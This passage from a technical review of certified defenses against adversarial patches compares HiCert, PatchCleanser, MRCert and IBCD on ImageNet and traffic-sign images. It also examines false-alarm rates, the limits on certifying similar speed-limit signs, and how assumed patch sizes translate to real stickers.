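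HiCert's guarantee also covers images that the classifier mislabels without a patch. PatchCensor and ViP guarantee an alarm only if a patch changes the original label. When that label is wrong, an attacker can use a patch that keeps it and prevents the alarm. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a cliff warning sign that the classifier labels as a "no limit" sign. Of the 8,751 ImageNet images that the classifier mislabeled, the plain agreement rule could guarantee an alarm for every harmful version of only one, while HiCert certified about two thirds at a threshold of 0.8.

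The defense still cannot handle some images because a mask can make the classifier confidently wrong. When a mask covered the dial of a combination lock, the classifier labeled the picture "padlock" with a confidence of 0.95. When a mask hid the flag in a picture of a flagpole beside a church, the classifier labeled it "church" with a confidence of 0.96.

### Why a higher certified accuracy can be misleading

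A higher threshold lets HiCert certify more images but also causes more alarms. The table shows Zhou and colleagues' results on clean ImageNet images, for patches covering 2% of the image. The classifier's accuracy was 82.5%, ignoring alarms. The false-alarm column gives a share of the correctly classified images, and the others give shares of all images.

| Rule | Certified accuracy | False alarms | Right label, certificate, no alarm | Wrong label, no alarm |
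|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agreement | 69.3% | 16.0% | 69.3% | 6.6% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.5 | 77.9% | 25.6% | 61.4% | 3.7% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.7 | 81.2% | 37.6% | 51.5% | 1.8% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.8 | 82.0% | 48.6% | 42.4% | 1.1% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.9 | 82.4% | 83.4% | 13.7% | 0.2% |

At a threshold of 0.8, HiCert certifies nearly every image that the classifier labels correctly, but it also raises an alarm on almost half of those images when no patch is present. Compared with plain agreement, certified accuracy rises by 12.7 points, while the share of images with a correct label, a certificate and no alarm falls by 26.9 points.

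At a threshold of 1, HiCert would certify every image because it would raise an alarm on every image. Its certified accuracy would equal the classifier's accuracy of 82.5%, but the defense would be useless. A detection result therefore needs to include at least the certified accuracy and the rate of false alarms.

An older defense, PatchGuard++, shows how much certified accuracy depends on the definition of certification. It raises an alarm only if the classifier gives a masked copy a different label with confidence above τ, and it certifies an image only if the classifier labels every masked copy correctly with confidence above τ. With the same classifier and a threshold of 0.8, Zhou and colleagues measured a certified accuracy of 42.4% for PatchGuard++ and false alarms on only 0.7% of correctly classified images. PatchGuard++ and HiCert both give a correct label with a certificate and no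 alarm on the same 42.4% of images. The classifier also labels another 39.6% correctly, which PatchGuard++ accepts without a certificate, while HiCert certifies them but raises an alarm on each.

Zhou and colleagues accept the extra alarms because they think safety-critical systems usually put safety ahead of usefulness. They compare HiCert with earthquake warning systems, which also produce many false alerts. They also argue that an alarm on a clean image offers no protection if an attacker can suppress it, as in the "yield" example. With a threshold of 0.8, HiCert's labels were correct on 97.5% of the clean images that raised no alarm, compared with 91.3% for plain agreement.

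This argument is stronger for a security checkpoint, another of their examples, than for a moving car. Inspectors can look again at whatever sets off an alarm, but a car has to act within seconds. Zhou and colleagues suggest taking several pictures in quick succession to reduce false alarms. This could help with a clean sign whose masked copies disagree from only some angles, but a sticker on the sign appears in every picture. They also recommend a lower threshold where false alarms matter more.

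The size of HiCert's advantage depends on the network. The figures in the table come from a transformer first trained on incomplete images, as in ViP. A threshold of 0.8 raised certified accuracy from 64.9% to 70.1% with an ordinary vision transformer and from 55.9% to 73.6% with a ResNet-50.

### Certificates for the image as received

Huang and colleagues run PatchCensor's agreement check on each incoming image and describe the guarantee as statistical. If the signs on the road resemble the clean test images, certified accuracy on those images estimates how often the classifier's answer is both right and safe from a patch. A car cannot use that average to decide whether to trust the label of the sign in front of it. The lack of an alarm on that one image also proves little, because the clean version may have had no certificate.

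A run-time certificate applies to the received image x̂ itself. Yatsura and colleagues proposed the idea in 2023 for models that label every pixel of an image. It rests on a simple symmetry. If someone can turn the clean image x into x̂ by changing the pixels in one region, then restoring the original pixels in that region turns x̂ back into x. The clean image therefore belongs to A(x̂), even though the car never sees it. If the software proves that the output D stays the same on every image in A(x̂), then

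D(x̂) = D(x).

The label is the one the defense would have given the clean image, so it can still be wrong if the defense misclassifies the clean sign. In the MRCert paper, Zhou and colleagues warn that an attacker could exploit such errors, because the wrong label would then come with a certificate.

Voting defenses can issue run-time certificates because their rule uses only the vote counts of the image they receive. In the earlier example with 224 columns, "stop" leads by 110 votes in image A, ten more than a certificate requires. A sticker could reduce this lead to 10, and the defense would then still output "stop" but issue no certificate. To keep its certificate after any permitted attack, the clean image would need a lead of 200. If only two labels received votes, the winning label would need 212 of the 224.

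### Why PatchCleanser cannot certify an attacked image

At run time, PatchCleanser's test would have to use the classifier's own label for the received image in place of the true one. It would then require that

f(x̂ ⊙ m ⊙ m′) = f(x̂) for all m and m′ in M.

A clean stop sign can pass this test. Suppose a sticker changes f(x̂), the classifier's label for the whole image, to "speed limit 45". Applying the mask m₀ that hides the sticker gives the same image as applying m₀ to the clean sign, and the classifier labels it "stop". This label differs from f(x̂), so the image with the sticker fails the test.

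The same reasoning applies to every clean image that passes the test. Once a patch has changed the label of the whole image, the label of the copy under m₀ no longer matches it. PatchCleanser's double masking can still recover "stop", but it cannot certify at run time that "stop" is the label of the clean sign. More training does not help, because the test fails more reliably as the classifier gets better at labeling the copy under m₀ correctly.

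Adapting PatchCleanser to two patches does not solve the problem either. Zhou and colleagues note that this version would use more masks to recover the label but would still require every masked copy to get the same label as the received image.

### How MRCert uses up to four masks

MRCert uses different tests for clean and attacked images. It chooses its output with the following steps, where a mask may occur more than once in a combination:

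1. If every copy with two masks has the same label as the whole image, MRCert returns that label.
2. Otherwise, it looks for a single mask whose label stays the same when any two further masks are added. If it finds one, it returns the label under that mask.
3. If this fails, it looks for a pair of masks whose label stays the same under any two further masks, and returns the label under that pair.
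4. If no pair passes, it returns the classifier's label for the whole image.

A clean sign usually gets its label from step 1. A sign with one effective sticker fails step 1, and the mask over the sticker then gives the right label in step 2. The later steps are mainly needed for the proof. To certify an image that already contains a sticker, MRCert has to show that no further patch could change the output, so the proof must also cover images with two stickers.

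The run-time certificate requires one more mask than the step that chose the label. If the label came from step 1, every copy with three masks must have that label. If it came from step 2, there must be a mask m₁ such that

f(x̂ ⊙ m₁ ⊙ m₂ ⊙ m₃ ⊙ m₄) = f(x̂ ⊙ m₁) for all m₂, m₃ and m₄ in M.

MRCert issues no certificate for labels from steps 3 and 4.

For the stop sign with a sticker, m₁ hides the sticker, and the label under m₁ is "stop". If someone adds a second patch, some mask m₂ hides it, so the copy with m₁ and m₂ no longer depends on either patch. By the condition above, the classifier labels this copy "stop", as it does every copy that adds one or two more masks.

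A false label cannot pass any of the first three steps, because each step tests its candidate label with every combination of two masks. One of those combinations is m₁ and m₂, which gives "stop", so only "stop" can pass. MRCert cannot reach step 4, because the pair m₁ and m₂ passes step 3. The output is therefore "stop" for every image within one patch of the received image, including the clean sign.

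Researchers can also check in advance whether a clean test image would keep its certificate after an attack. If the classifier correctly labels the clean image and every copy with up to four masks, then every permitted patched version gets both the right label and a run-time certificate. This guarantee is called a round-trip certificate. Four masks hide much more of the image than two, so fewer images meet the condition.

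### Results on attacked images

Zhou and colleagues compared MRCert with PatchCURE, a masking defense that is newer and faster than PatchCleanser, using the same underlying network for both. For each of 500 ImageNet images, they ran an attack that had full access to that network but no knowledge of either defense, and kept the most damaging patched version.

The next table gives results for these attacked images and for the full set of clean images. "Flipped images" are the attacked images that the undefended network misread, and "flipped images certified" is the share of them that received both the right label and a run-time certificate.

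| Patch | Defense | Clean accuracy | Clean images certified | Round-trip certified | Right label on attacked images | Flipped images certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pixels | MRCert | 81.3% | 57.8% | 38.7% | 62.4% | 35.1% |
| 16 pixels | PatchCURE | 81.6% | 63.5% | impossible | 67.6% | 0% |
| 32 pixels | MRCert | 81.3% | 39.5% | 15.6% | 49.0% | 24.8% |
| 32 pixels | PatchCURE | 81.4% | 53.4% | impossible | 62.2% | 0% |

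PatchCURE returned the correct label more often, especially with the larger patch, but it could not certify any of the flipped images. MRCert would give a car fewer correct labels under attack but could certify some of them as safe to use, provided it labels the clean sign correctly.

For 16-pixel patches, the round-trip figure (38.7%) is higher than the figure in the last column (35.1%), even though the round-trip figures hold for every possible patch of the given size and the last column covers only one attack. The last column leaves out images that the undefended network still classified correctly after the attack, and these are easier to certify. MRCert correctly labeled and certified 44.2% of all 500 attacked images.

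A voting defense in the same study had round-trip certified accuracies of 30.5% and 12.1% for the two patch sizes. MRCert did somewhat better at both sizes, and its clean accuracy was about ten points higher. With 32-pixel patches, however, the voting defense certified slightly more clean images, 41.2% compared with 39.5% for MRCert.

A missing certificate is weak evidence of an attack. When certifying against 32-pixel patches, MRCert gives no certificate to about half of the clean images it labels correctly. A car that raised an alarm whenever a certificate was missing would have roughly as many false alarms as one that used HiCert at a threshold of 0.8.

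MRCert's certificate also depends on the received image being either clean or changed in only one region of the permitted size, which the car cannot check from the image. If the sign already has two separate stickers, the clean image may lie outside A(x̂). MRCert's label would still be stable against one further patch, but it would not be guaranteed to match the clean sign's label. Zhou and colleagues outline a version for N patches, which would need up to 2N masks for a round-trip certificate, but they leave its proof and implementation to later work.

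## Why traffic signs are hard to certify

Ordinary classifiers do very well on traffic signs, which have standard shapes, flat colors and only a few dozen classes. Saxena and colleagues found that an undefended ResNet-50 classified 99.2% of clean GTSRB signs correctly. But with the same normally trained network, PatchCleanser certified only 4.8% of 2,000 test signs against a patch covering 2.4% of the image. With the "wide CNN", a smaller network of five convolutional layers, it certified 1.7%. On ImageNet, where ordinary classification is much harder, PatchCleanser had certified 41.6% of images with a normally trained ResNet.

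### Masks over the symbol

The masks cover about the same share of the image as those on ImageNet. For crops of 32 by 32 pixels, Saxena and colleagues used a grid of 36 masks, each 9 by 9 pixels, so one mask hides 7.9% of the crop. But the details that distinguish one sign from another are concentrated in a small area. A mask over a dog's head leaves the legs, tail and fur visible. German speed-limit signs all have the same red ring and white disc, so only the digits distinguish a 30 from an 80. Warning signs likewise share a red triangle and differ in the small picture inside it.

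Saxena and colleagues measured how often the normally trained wide CNN misread signs under a single mask. The error rate was about 3% for masks at the border of the crop and between 50% and 59% for each of the four masks over the center. With this network, PatchCleanser certified none of the 651 speed-limit signs.

For a certificate, the network must label all 666 masked copies correctly, and 138 of them include at least one of the four central masks. A sign that stays readable under one central mask must also stay readable under the other three and under every pair of masks. The certified share is therefore much lower than one might expect from the error rates for single masks.

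PatchCleanser also slightly lowered ResNet-50's accuracy under actual patches, from 76.6% to 74.6%. The network often misclassified the masked copies of the image that PatchCleanser uses to determine its output.

### Training on the defense's own masks

Saxena and colleagues therefore trained the networks on masked signs. Their method, mask-aware training, adjusts the network's parameters θ to minimize the average of

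ℓ( f_θ(x ⊙ mᵢ ⊙ mⱼ), y )

over the training signs x and over random pairs of masks from PatchCleanser's own grid. Here ℓ is the usual measure of how far the network's output is from the true label y. The software draws mask mⱼ uniformly from all 36. It draws mᵢ from the central 4 by 4 block of the grid half of the time and from the whole grid otherwise, so mᵢ falls in the central block in 72% of cases instead of 44%. In these experiments every training sign had masks on it.

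| Network | Training | Clean accuracy, no defense | Clean accuracy, PatchCleanser | Certified accuracy | Under patches, no defense | Under patches, PatchCleanser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide CNN | normal | 97.9% | 93.8% | 1.7% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
| Wide CNN | mask-aware | 97.3% | 93.2% | 53.5% | 70.0% | 80.9% |
| ResNet-50 | normal | 99.2% | 96.1% | 4.8% | 76.6% | 74.6% |
| ResNet-50 | mask-aware | 97.9% | 93.7% | 60.0% | 80.7% | 85.7% |

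With PatchCleanser in place, the new training lowered clean accuracy by 0.6 points for the wide CNN and 2.4 points for the ResNet-50. The total drop is larger because PatchCleanser itself causes errors on clean signs. A normally trained ResNet-50 without a defense misclassified 0.8% of clean signs, while the defended mask-aware network misclassified 6.3%.

The gain in certified accuracy is real, but the baseline is weak. Saxena and colleagues call the normally trained version the "original" PatchCleanser, although they acknowledge that Xiang and colleagues already trained their networks with Cutout. Saxena and colleagues did not test Cutout, or Saha and colleagues' Greedy Cutout, on signs. On SVHN's house numbers, where a small digit also determines the class, Cutout alone raised a ResNet's certified accuracy from 0.9% to 65.3%. Cutout might therefore produce much of the same gain on signs,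 and nobody has measured how much the bias toward the center adds.

Saxena and colleagues used 2,000 of the 12,630 test images and trained each network once, so another training run could change the results by an unknown amount. This variation is unlikely to matter for a gain of more than 50 points, but it could matter for the 6.5-point difference between the two networks. The figures for accuracy under patches are less reliable, because all the patches were digital and none was designed to defeat the defense.

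It is also unclear how the improvement divides between classes. The 60.0% is 1,200 of the 2,000 signs, and 1,349 of the 2,000 are not speed limits, so a defense could reach this figure without certifying a single speed-limit sign. This defense probably does certify some, since mask-aware training removed the concentration of errors under the central masks. Under those masks, the network has to rely on what Saxena and colleagues call peripheral cues. On a warning sign, these could be the ends of a pictogram, but on a speed-limit sign with most of its digits hidden, little is left except the edges of the digits and the scenery behind the sign. If the network uses the scenery, the certificates on the test images are still valid, but the certified share may well fall on roads that look different.

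### Detection on signs

Certified detection can cover more signs than certified recovery. The results below come from Saxena and colleagues, the HiCert paper by Zhou and colleagues, and Huang's 2023 thesis on PatchCensor, *Patch Robustness Certification for Transformer via Black-box Testing Approach*. The Minority Reports variant is Huang's faster version of Minority Reports, which uses fewer mask positions and a ResNet-50. For the detection defenses, clean accuracy counts correct predictions whether or not the defense raises an alarm.

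| Defense | Guarantee | Patch area | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derandomized smoothing | recovery | 2% | 52.7% | 16.0% |
| PatchGuard | recovery | 2% | 68.6% | 33.6% |
| PatchCleanser, mask-aware ResNet-50 | recovery | 2.4% | 93.7% | 60.0% |
| Minority Reports variant | detection | 2% | 96.4% | 54.7% |
| PatchCensor | detection | 2% | 97.1% | 70.3% |
| Plain agreement of masked copies | detection | 2% | 97.5% | 74.3% |
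| HiCert, threshold 0.8 | detection | 2% | 97.5% | 91.7% |

Two of these figures are uncertain because Huang reports two values for each. PatchCensor has 83.7% in Huang's summary and 70.3% in the detailed results, while the Minority Reports variant has 54.7% in the summary and 48.4% in the detailed results. Zhou and colleagues noticed the discrepancy for PatchCensor and used the lower figure, but they used the higher figure for the Minority Reports variant. PatchCensor leads by 16 points in the table, but by 22 in Huang's detailed results.

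HiCert's 91.7% includes many signs on which the alarm goes off with no patch present. Zhou and colleagues report false-alarm rates only for ImageNet, but the rate for signs follows from their other results. The correctly read signs on which HiCert stays silent are the ones that PatchGuard++ certifies at the same threshold, and at 0.8 they make up 54.1% of the test set. The classifier reads 97.5% of signs correctly, so the share of correctly read signs that raise an alarm is

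(97.5 − 54.1) / 97.5 = 44.5%.

The same calculation for ImageNet gives 48.6%, which matches the published rate. For signs, it gives these results:

| Rule | Certified accuracy | Right label, certificate, no alarm | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agreement | 74.3% | 74.3% | 23.8% |
| HiCert, threshold 0.5 | 80.7% | 69.0% | 29.2% |
| HiCert, threshold 0.7 | 87.7% | 61.0% | 37.4% |
| HiCert, threshold 0.8 | 91.7% | 54.1% | 44.5% |
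| HiCert, threshold 0.9 | 96.6% | 39.9% | 59.1% |

Under plain agreement, correctly classified signs set off the alarm more often than correctly classified ImageNet pictures (23.8% against 16.0%), even though the classifier makes far fewer errors on signs. Huang's results are consistent with this. PatchCensor raised an alarm on about 29% of clean signs after training on images with missing blocks, and on about 59% without that training. Huang suggests that a missing block does more damage to sign images because the sign fills most of the crop, so the block usually falls on it. With patches covering a quarter of the image, PatchCensor certified 28.3% of signs, compared with 45.6% of ImageNet pictures.

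High accuracy on clean signs is a poor predictor of how many of them a defense can certify. Zhou and colleagues tested plain agreement with three networks against a smaller patch, 16 pixels wide in a 224-pixel image. An ordinary vision transformer classified 98.8% of clean signs correctly and certified 59.1%. A ResNet-50 classified 97.9% correctly and certified 42.8%. The transformer first trained on incomplete images had the lowest clean accuracy, 97.5%, but certified the most signs, 82.2%.

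A missing certificate is also weaker evidence of danger on signs than on ImageNet. Zhou and colleagues used 32-pixel patches to attack images that plain agreement could not certify. They evaded the alarm on almost all the ImageNet images but on only a little more than a quarter of the signs. Their attack did not take the defense into account, so a better one might succeed more often. One vulnerable sign was a 50 km/h limit. The classifier labeled it correctly but labeled some of its masked copies as 100, and a patch on the sign caused a wrong label without an alarm.

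HiCert's 91.7% is not comparable with PatchCleanser's 60.0%, because HiCert may respond to a patch by raising an alarm instead of classifying the sign, which leaves the car without a speed limit. The experiments also used different patch sizes, networks and test images.

### What no defense can certify

Better training can help only up to a point, because some pairs of signs are too similar for any defense to certify both. Take two clean images, x₃₀ and x₈₀, with the true labels "30" and "80". Suppose they differ only inside the union of two regions P₁ and P₂, each of which the threat model allows as a patch. Now build a third image z:

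z equals x₈₀ inside P₁ and x₃₀ everywhere else.

The image z differs from x₃₀ only inside P₁ and from x₈₀ only inside P₂, so an attacker can produce it from either sign with one patch. A recovery certificate for x₃₀ requires D(z) = "30", and one for x₈₀ requires D(z) = "80". The defense D gives z a single label, so at most one of the two signs can have a certificate. This argument does not depend on how D works, so it applies to voting, masking and any future method.

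For example, idealized 32 by 32 pixel crops of a 30 sign and an 80 sign might differ only in the first digit, which is 5 pixels wide and 10 pixels tall. Two 5 by 5 patches, one above the other, cover this digit. The image z has the top half of the 8 and the bottom half of the 3, which together look rather like a 9. Nothing in z indicates whether the sign was a 30 or an 80 before the attack.

The German limits 20, 30, 50, 60, 70 and 80 all end in 0. If the six signs differ only in that small box, the argument applies to every pair of them, so at most one of the six can have a recovery certificate.

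Detection is possible for closer pairs. A 3 and an 8 differ on the left side of both loops, and if these differences span more than five pixels in height, no single 5 by 5 patch covers them. A detection defense can then certify both signs and raise an alarm on z. But if one permitted region covers the whole difference, as a 10 by 10 patch would, the clean 80 sign is a patched version of the 30 sign. A detection certificate for the 30 requires the defense to label this image "30" or raise an alarm, so it cannot also label the clean 80 correctly without an alarm. A defense can still certify both signs by raising false alarms, which is how HiCert gets close to 100% at high thresholds.

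This difference between one region and two resembles a standard result about error-correcting codes, that a code able to detect two errors can correct one. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved a general version for classifiers. A defense that detects every attack up to some distance, and accepts clean images without an alarm, can be turned into one that recovers the right label up to half that distance. The proof works for any measure of distance, including the number of patches needed to turn one image into another. Detecting every two-patch attack is therefore as hard in principle as recovering the label under one patch. The conversion has no practical use because, after an alarm, it searches all images within one patch of the received image for one that raises no alarm.

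Real photographs meet the condition only approximately. A photograph of a 30 sign and one of an 80 sign differ at nearly every pixel because the light, angle, dirt and background vary, so the argument does not strictly rule out certificates for both. But for every photograph of a 30 sign, there is an equally realistic image of the same scene with an 80 on the pole, and a defense cannot certify both. If the six limits were equally likely in every scene, and their images differed only within two patches, certified recovery could not exceed one in six of these signs on average. In practice, the scene gives some information about the limit, since a 30 is rare on an open motorway. The true ceiling is therefore higher and hard to calculate.

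PatchCleanser also fails to certify some signs that this argument would allow it to certify. Its masks are 9 pixels wide and the patch is only 5, so two masks side by side can hide both digits. The masked copies of a 30 and an 80 are then identical, and the classifier must misclassify at least one of them.

Changing the signs themselves would raise the maximum certified accuracy of every defense. Huang suggests giving traffic signs more varied textures, and tested the idea on handwritten digits. Derandomized smoothing with columns two pixels wide certified 52.8% of ordinary MNIST images against a 5 by 5 patch. After Huang gave each digit its own color, the same method certified 86.0%, and clean accuracy rose from 96.7% to 100%. Huang calls this a toy example, and the color alone was enough to identify the digit. The equivalent for speed limits would be a different background color for each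 limit, so that a 30 and an 80 differed across the whole disc. Stop signs and speed limit signs already differ in shape and color over most of their area.

### When a sticker changes the digit

The certificates discussed so far treat the label of the clean image as the right answer, whatever the attacker adds. This works well for stickers that don't mislead people. In 2019, researchers at the security company McAfee put about two inches (5 cm) of black tape on a 35 mph sign, lengthening the middle stroke of the 3. The cameras of two Teslas built in 2016 read the sign as 85. In a test drive with cruise control, one car began to accelerate toward that speed before the driver braked. The researchers had started with four stickers based on attacks against their own classifier, and found by removing stickers that one plain strip was enough. A newer version of the camera, made by Mobileye, read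 the sign correctly in limited tests.

Many people who saw the taped sign did not notice the alteration and still read it as 35, so a certified defense that returned "35" would have matched their reading. According to Fortune (2020), Mobileye replied that such a change can fool human drivers too.

That reply fits a more careful attacker better. Someone could use black film to close both loops of the 3 on a 30 sign so neatly that drivers would read an ordinary 80. If the film fitted inside one permitted patch, a recovery certificate for the original sign would guarantee that the defended model still output "30". That output would match the legal limit, but the model would also output "30" for an identical picture of a genuine 80 sign.

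Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, produced errors of this kind in a model certified against changes of up to 0.4 in every pixel. The model's certified accuracy on handwritten digits was 87%. The researchers altered 100 digits by hand within this bound, and people gave 88% of them a new label. The model agreed with people on only 12% of the altered images. The changes were not confined to a patch, but the errors have the same cause. The certificate covered changes large enough to turn one digit into another, so the model was wrong when it kept the old label.

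A guarantee that covers larger patches is therefore not always safer for sign reading. If the patch can be large enough to rewrite a digit, the guarantee requires the model to ignore the only part of the sign that states the limit. Tramèr and colleagues argue more generally that no simple measure of distance separates changes that alter an image's meaning from those that do not. The guarantee could instead cover only the fact that the sign is a speed limit, since the ring and disc remain visible around a small patch. The car would then need another source for the number, such as a map, whose stored limit does not change when someone alters the sign. Fortune reported that carmakers were already adding map data on speed limits to their systems at the time of the McAfee tests.

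## The patch-size assumption

Most certified defenses assume one square patch that covers about 2% of the pixels. The sticker size this allows depends on the image, which is a crop around the sign for a sign classifier and the whole camera frame for a detector.

### From pixels to centimeters

Suppose a sign is 75 cm across and the crop fits it exactly. A square with 2% of the crop's area has sides √0.02 = 14.1% as long as the crop's, so on the sign it measures

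0.141 × 75 cm = 10.6 cm.

Viewing distance makes no difference, because the sign and the sticker shrink together and the software resizes every crop to the same number of pixels. The 5 by 5 pixel patches used by Saxena and colleagues would be 11.7 cm wide on such a sign, and so would their 20 by 20 pixel patches on crops of 128 by 128 pixels.

The physical size of the 2% square depends on how tightly the detector crops the sign. The square grows to 12.7 cm on a side if the detector leaves a margin and the crop spans 90 cm, and shrinks to 8.5 cm if the detector cuts off the sign's edges and the crop spans 60 cm.

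The physical width of a 2% patch also depends on the size of the sign. Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022), in *REAP*, note that American stop signs come in widths of 24, 36 and 48 inches. A square covering 2% of the image is 8.6, 12.9 and 17.2 cm wide on these signs, respectively. The same 12 cm sticker is therefore within the guarantee on the two larger signs but not on the smallest. Hingun and colleagues argue that inches are more useful than pixel counts for judging the threat.

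Most proofs also assume that the square's sides are parallel to the edges of the image. If someone turns a 10.6 cm sticker by 45 degrees, the smallest upright square that contains it is 15 cm wide and has twice the area. A 2% guarantee that covers upright square stickers up to 10.6 cm wide therefore covers them at every angle only up to 7.5 cm.

In the full camera frame, an object's width in pixels is

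focal length in pixels × real width / distance.

Take a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels and a frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, which gives a horizontal field of view of about 51 degrees. The 10.6 cm sticker on the 75 cm sign then has these dimensions:

| Distance | Width of the sign | Width of the sticker | Share of the crop | Share of the frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 50 pixels | 7 pixels | 2% | 0.0024% |
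| 10 m | 150 pixels | 21 pixels | 2% | 0.022% |

In their 2023 survey, Xiang and colleagues warn that a patch can grow as the vehicle approaches. The sticker's share of the frame rises ninefold between 30 and 10 meters, but its share of a crop that follows the sign does not grow. The sticker would fill 2% of the frame only at a distance of about one meter. At 10 meters, a square that fills 2% of the frame would be about a meter wide and could hide the whole sign.

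### Larger patches

Xiang and colleagues measured how PatchCleanser's certified accuracy on ImageNet falls as the patch grows, using a ViT-B classifier and a fixed 36 masks. The second column gives the width of a patch that would cover the same share of a tightly cropped 75 cm sign.

| Patch area | Equivalent width on the sign | Share of the image under one mask | Certified accuracy on ImageNet |
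|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.5 cm | 6% | 66.4% |
| 2% | 10.6 cm | 8% | 62.1% |
| 3% | 13.0 cm | 9% | 59.0% |
| 8.2% (64 × 64 pixels) | 21.4 cm | 16% | 46.1% |
| 25% (112 × 112 pixels) | 37.5 cm | 34% | 20.5% |

The masks grow with the patch, and two masks for the 112-pixel patch can hide about 65% of the picture. Clean accuracy was still above 80% at this size, so a defense can lose most of its certificates and still work well on ordinary images.

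The accuracies in the table come from photographs of animals and objects. On signs, where the symbol is small, certified accuracy may well fall faster as patches grow. Saxena and colleagues tested only patches of 2.4%.

Voting defenses cannot certify any image once the patch exceeds a certain width. With columns 19 pixels wide on a 224-pixel image, a patch 94 pixels wide can affect 112 of the 224 votes, so only a unanimous vote can be certified. No image can be certified against a wider patch. Xiang and colleagues measured a certified accuracy of zero for both derandomized smoothing and Clipped BagNet against 96-pixel patches. *PatchDEMUX* reports a similar decline for classifiers that give an image several labels. Its guarantees are fairly strong for patches up to 2% of the image, weaker from 8% and close to zero at 32%.

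### Strips and pairs of stickers

A strip of tape can have the same area as a small square and still stick out from under every mask. To handle strips, Xiang and colleagues considered every rectangle with at most 1% of the pixels, which is 501 pixels in a 224 by 224 image. There are thousands of such rectangles, but each fits inside at least one of six larger ones, so the defense needs masks for only six shapes. For example, a rectangle 10 pixels high can be at most 50 pixels wide, so it fits inside the one that measures 12 by 83.

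Xiang and colleagues tested this defense on 500 ImageNet pictures. Certified accuracy was 68.2% against a square patch covering 1% of the picture and 49.8% against any rectangular patch of that area. The certificate is harder to obtain because the masks now include strips across the whole picture, and the classifier has to be right under every pair of masks, including pairs of different shapes. Clean accuracy rose slightly, from 84.2% to 85.4%. They explain that a wrong dissenting label is less likely to survive the second round when there are more masks.

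Another test, also on 500 pictures, divided the same area between two patches. PatchCleanser certified 63.2% of the pictures against one 2% square but only 45.8% against two 1% squares. The two patches can be anywhere, so each round has to use two masks at once, and a picture is certified only if the classifier gives the right label under every combination of up to four masks. With the usual grid of 36 masks, that requires checking 66,711 masked versions of each picture instead of 666.

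With 500 pictures, each of these figures has a margin of error of about four percentage points either way. Both drops are more than 17 points, too large to be due to chance.

Certified detection seems to lose less. Zhou and colleagues tested HiCert on 5,000 ImageNet pictures with a total patch area of 1%, either as one rectangle of any shape or as two squares. Its certified accuracy fell only slightly, more for the two squares than for the rectangle, but it raised more false alarms.

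A one-patch certificate applies only if all the stickers fit inside one patch of the assumed size, whatever their total area. Two 5 cm stickers side by side fit into a 10.6 cm square, so a certificate for one patch of that size covers them. If the attacker moves one of them to the opposite edge of the sign, the certificate no longer applies.

### When the defender guesses wrong

The defender has to choose a patch size before any attack. *PatchCleanser* calls for a "conservative estimation", meaning a size more likely to be too large than too small.

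Overestimating the patch size is safe but reduces the number of certificates. Suppose the real patch is 32 pixels wide and the defender prepares for one 64 pixels wide, with four times the area. The masks still hide the patch, so every certificate is valid. But the certification test depends only on the masks, so certified accuracy on ImageNet drops from 62.1% to 46.1%, the same as for a 64-pixel patch. Clean accuracy barely changes.

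Now suppose the defender prepares for a sticker 32 pixels wide and the actual sticker is 40 pixels wide, a difference of less than 3 cm on the 75 cm sign. PatchCleanser's masks are 64 pixels wide, so one of them may still hide the larger sticker. But at about a third of all positions, no mask hides it completely, and an attacker who knows the grid can pick one of those. The best mask then leaves a strip up to four pixels wide uncovered along one or two edges of the sticker. The proof no longer rules out a successful attack, though such a thin strip may not be enough to mislead the classifier.

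Voting defenses depend less on guessing the patch size. Their output is the same whatever size the defender expects, and the winning class's lead determines how wide a patch the prediction can withstand. In the earlier example with 224 columns, "stop" led by 110 votes in image A. A patch m pixels wide can reduce this lead by 2(m + 18), so the certificate holds for every patch up to 37 pixels wide. The defender can calculate this limit for each image after the vote, while PatchCleanser needs the patch size in advance to build its masks.

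Researchers have not settled how to choose the patch size. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) says that finding a "proper" size for a system in operation is challenging, and Lyu and colleagues leave unknown patch sizes to future work.

### Estimating the size from the attacked image

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches*, try to avoid assuming a patch size in advance. Their method, IBCD, estimates the size from the received image and then runs an existing defense such as PatchCleanser with that estimate.

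IBCD assumes that the patch covers at most a quarter of the image and starts with masks at least that large. As in PatchCleanser, it looks for a mask under which the predicted label stays the same whichever second mask is added, and it takes this label as the true one. It then repeats the search with smaller and smaller masks. As long as some mask gives the same stable label, IBCD treats the masks as large enough to hide the patch. When no mask does, it stops and returns the previous mask size as its estimate of the patch size.

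In the experiments, the estimates were always too large. With a vision transformer on ImageNet, they had this effect on PatchCleanser's certified accuracy:

| Real patch width | Estimated width | Certified accuracy, real width | Certified accuracy, estimated width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 pixels | 51 pixels | 57.9% | 53.3% |
| 50 pixels | 85 pixels | 53.2% | 31.9% |
| 110 pixels | 141 pixels | 22.0% | 9.6% |

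The results for a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 are hard to interpret because its clean accuracy was about 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes.

As with a guessed patch size, the guarantee holds if the estimate is too large but not if it is too small. Yang and colleagues offer a proof that IBCD never underestimates the size. The proof assumes that the patch misleads the classifier whenever even one of its pixels is visible. They call this the strongest possible attack, but it also makes the patch easiest to measure, because a mask that is even slightly too small leaves the classifier misled.

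A real attacker can use a pattern that behaves differently, such as a 20 cm sticker that stops working once a mask covers the middle 10 cm. IBCD would find a stable label with masks smaller than the sticker, keep shrinking them and underestimate the sticker's size. PatchCleanser might still produce the right label with that estimate, but its proof would not apply. The estimate depends on pixels the attacker controls, so the attacker can influence the size of the masks.

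IBCD's first step, which uses the largest masks, does not have this weakness. A defender could skip the search and use only those masks. That would restore the guarantee for patches up to a quarter of the image, but only for images that pass PatchCleanser's test at that size, about one in five on ImageNet.

### Changes spread over several regions

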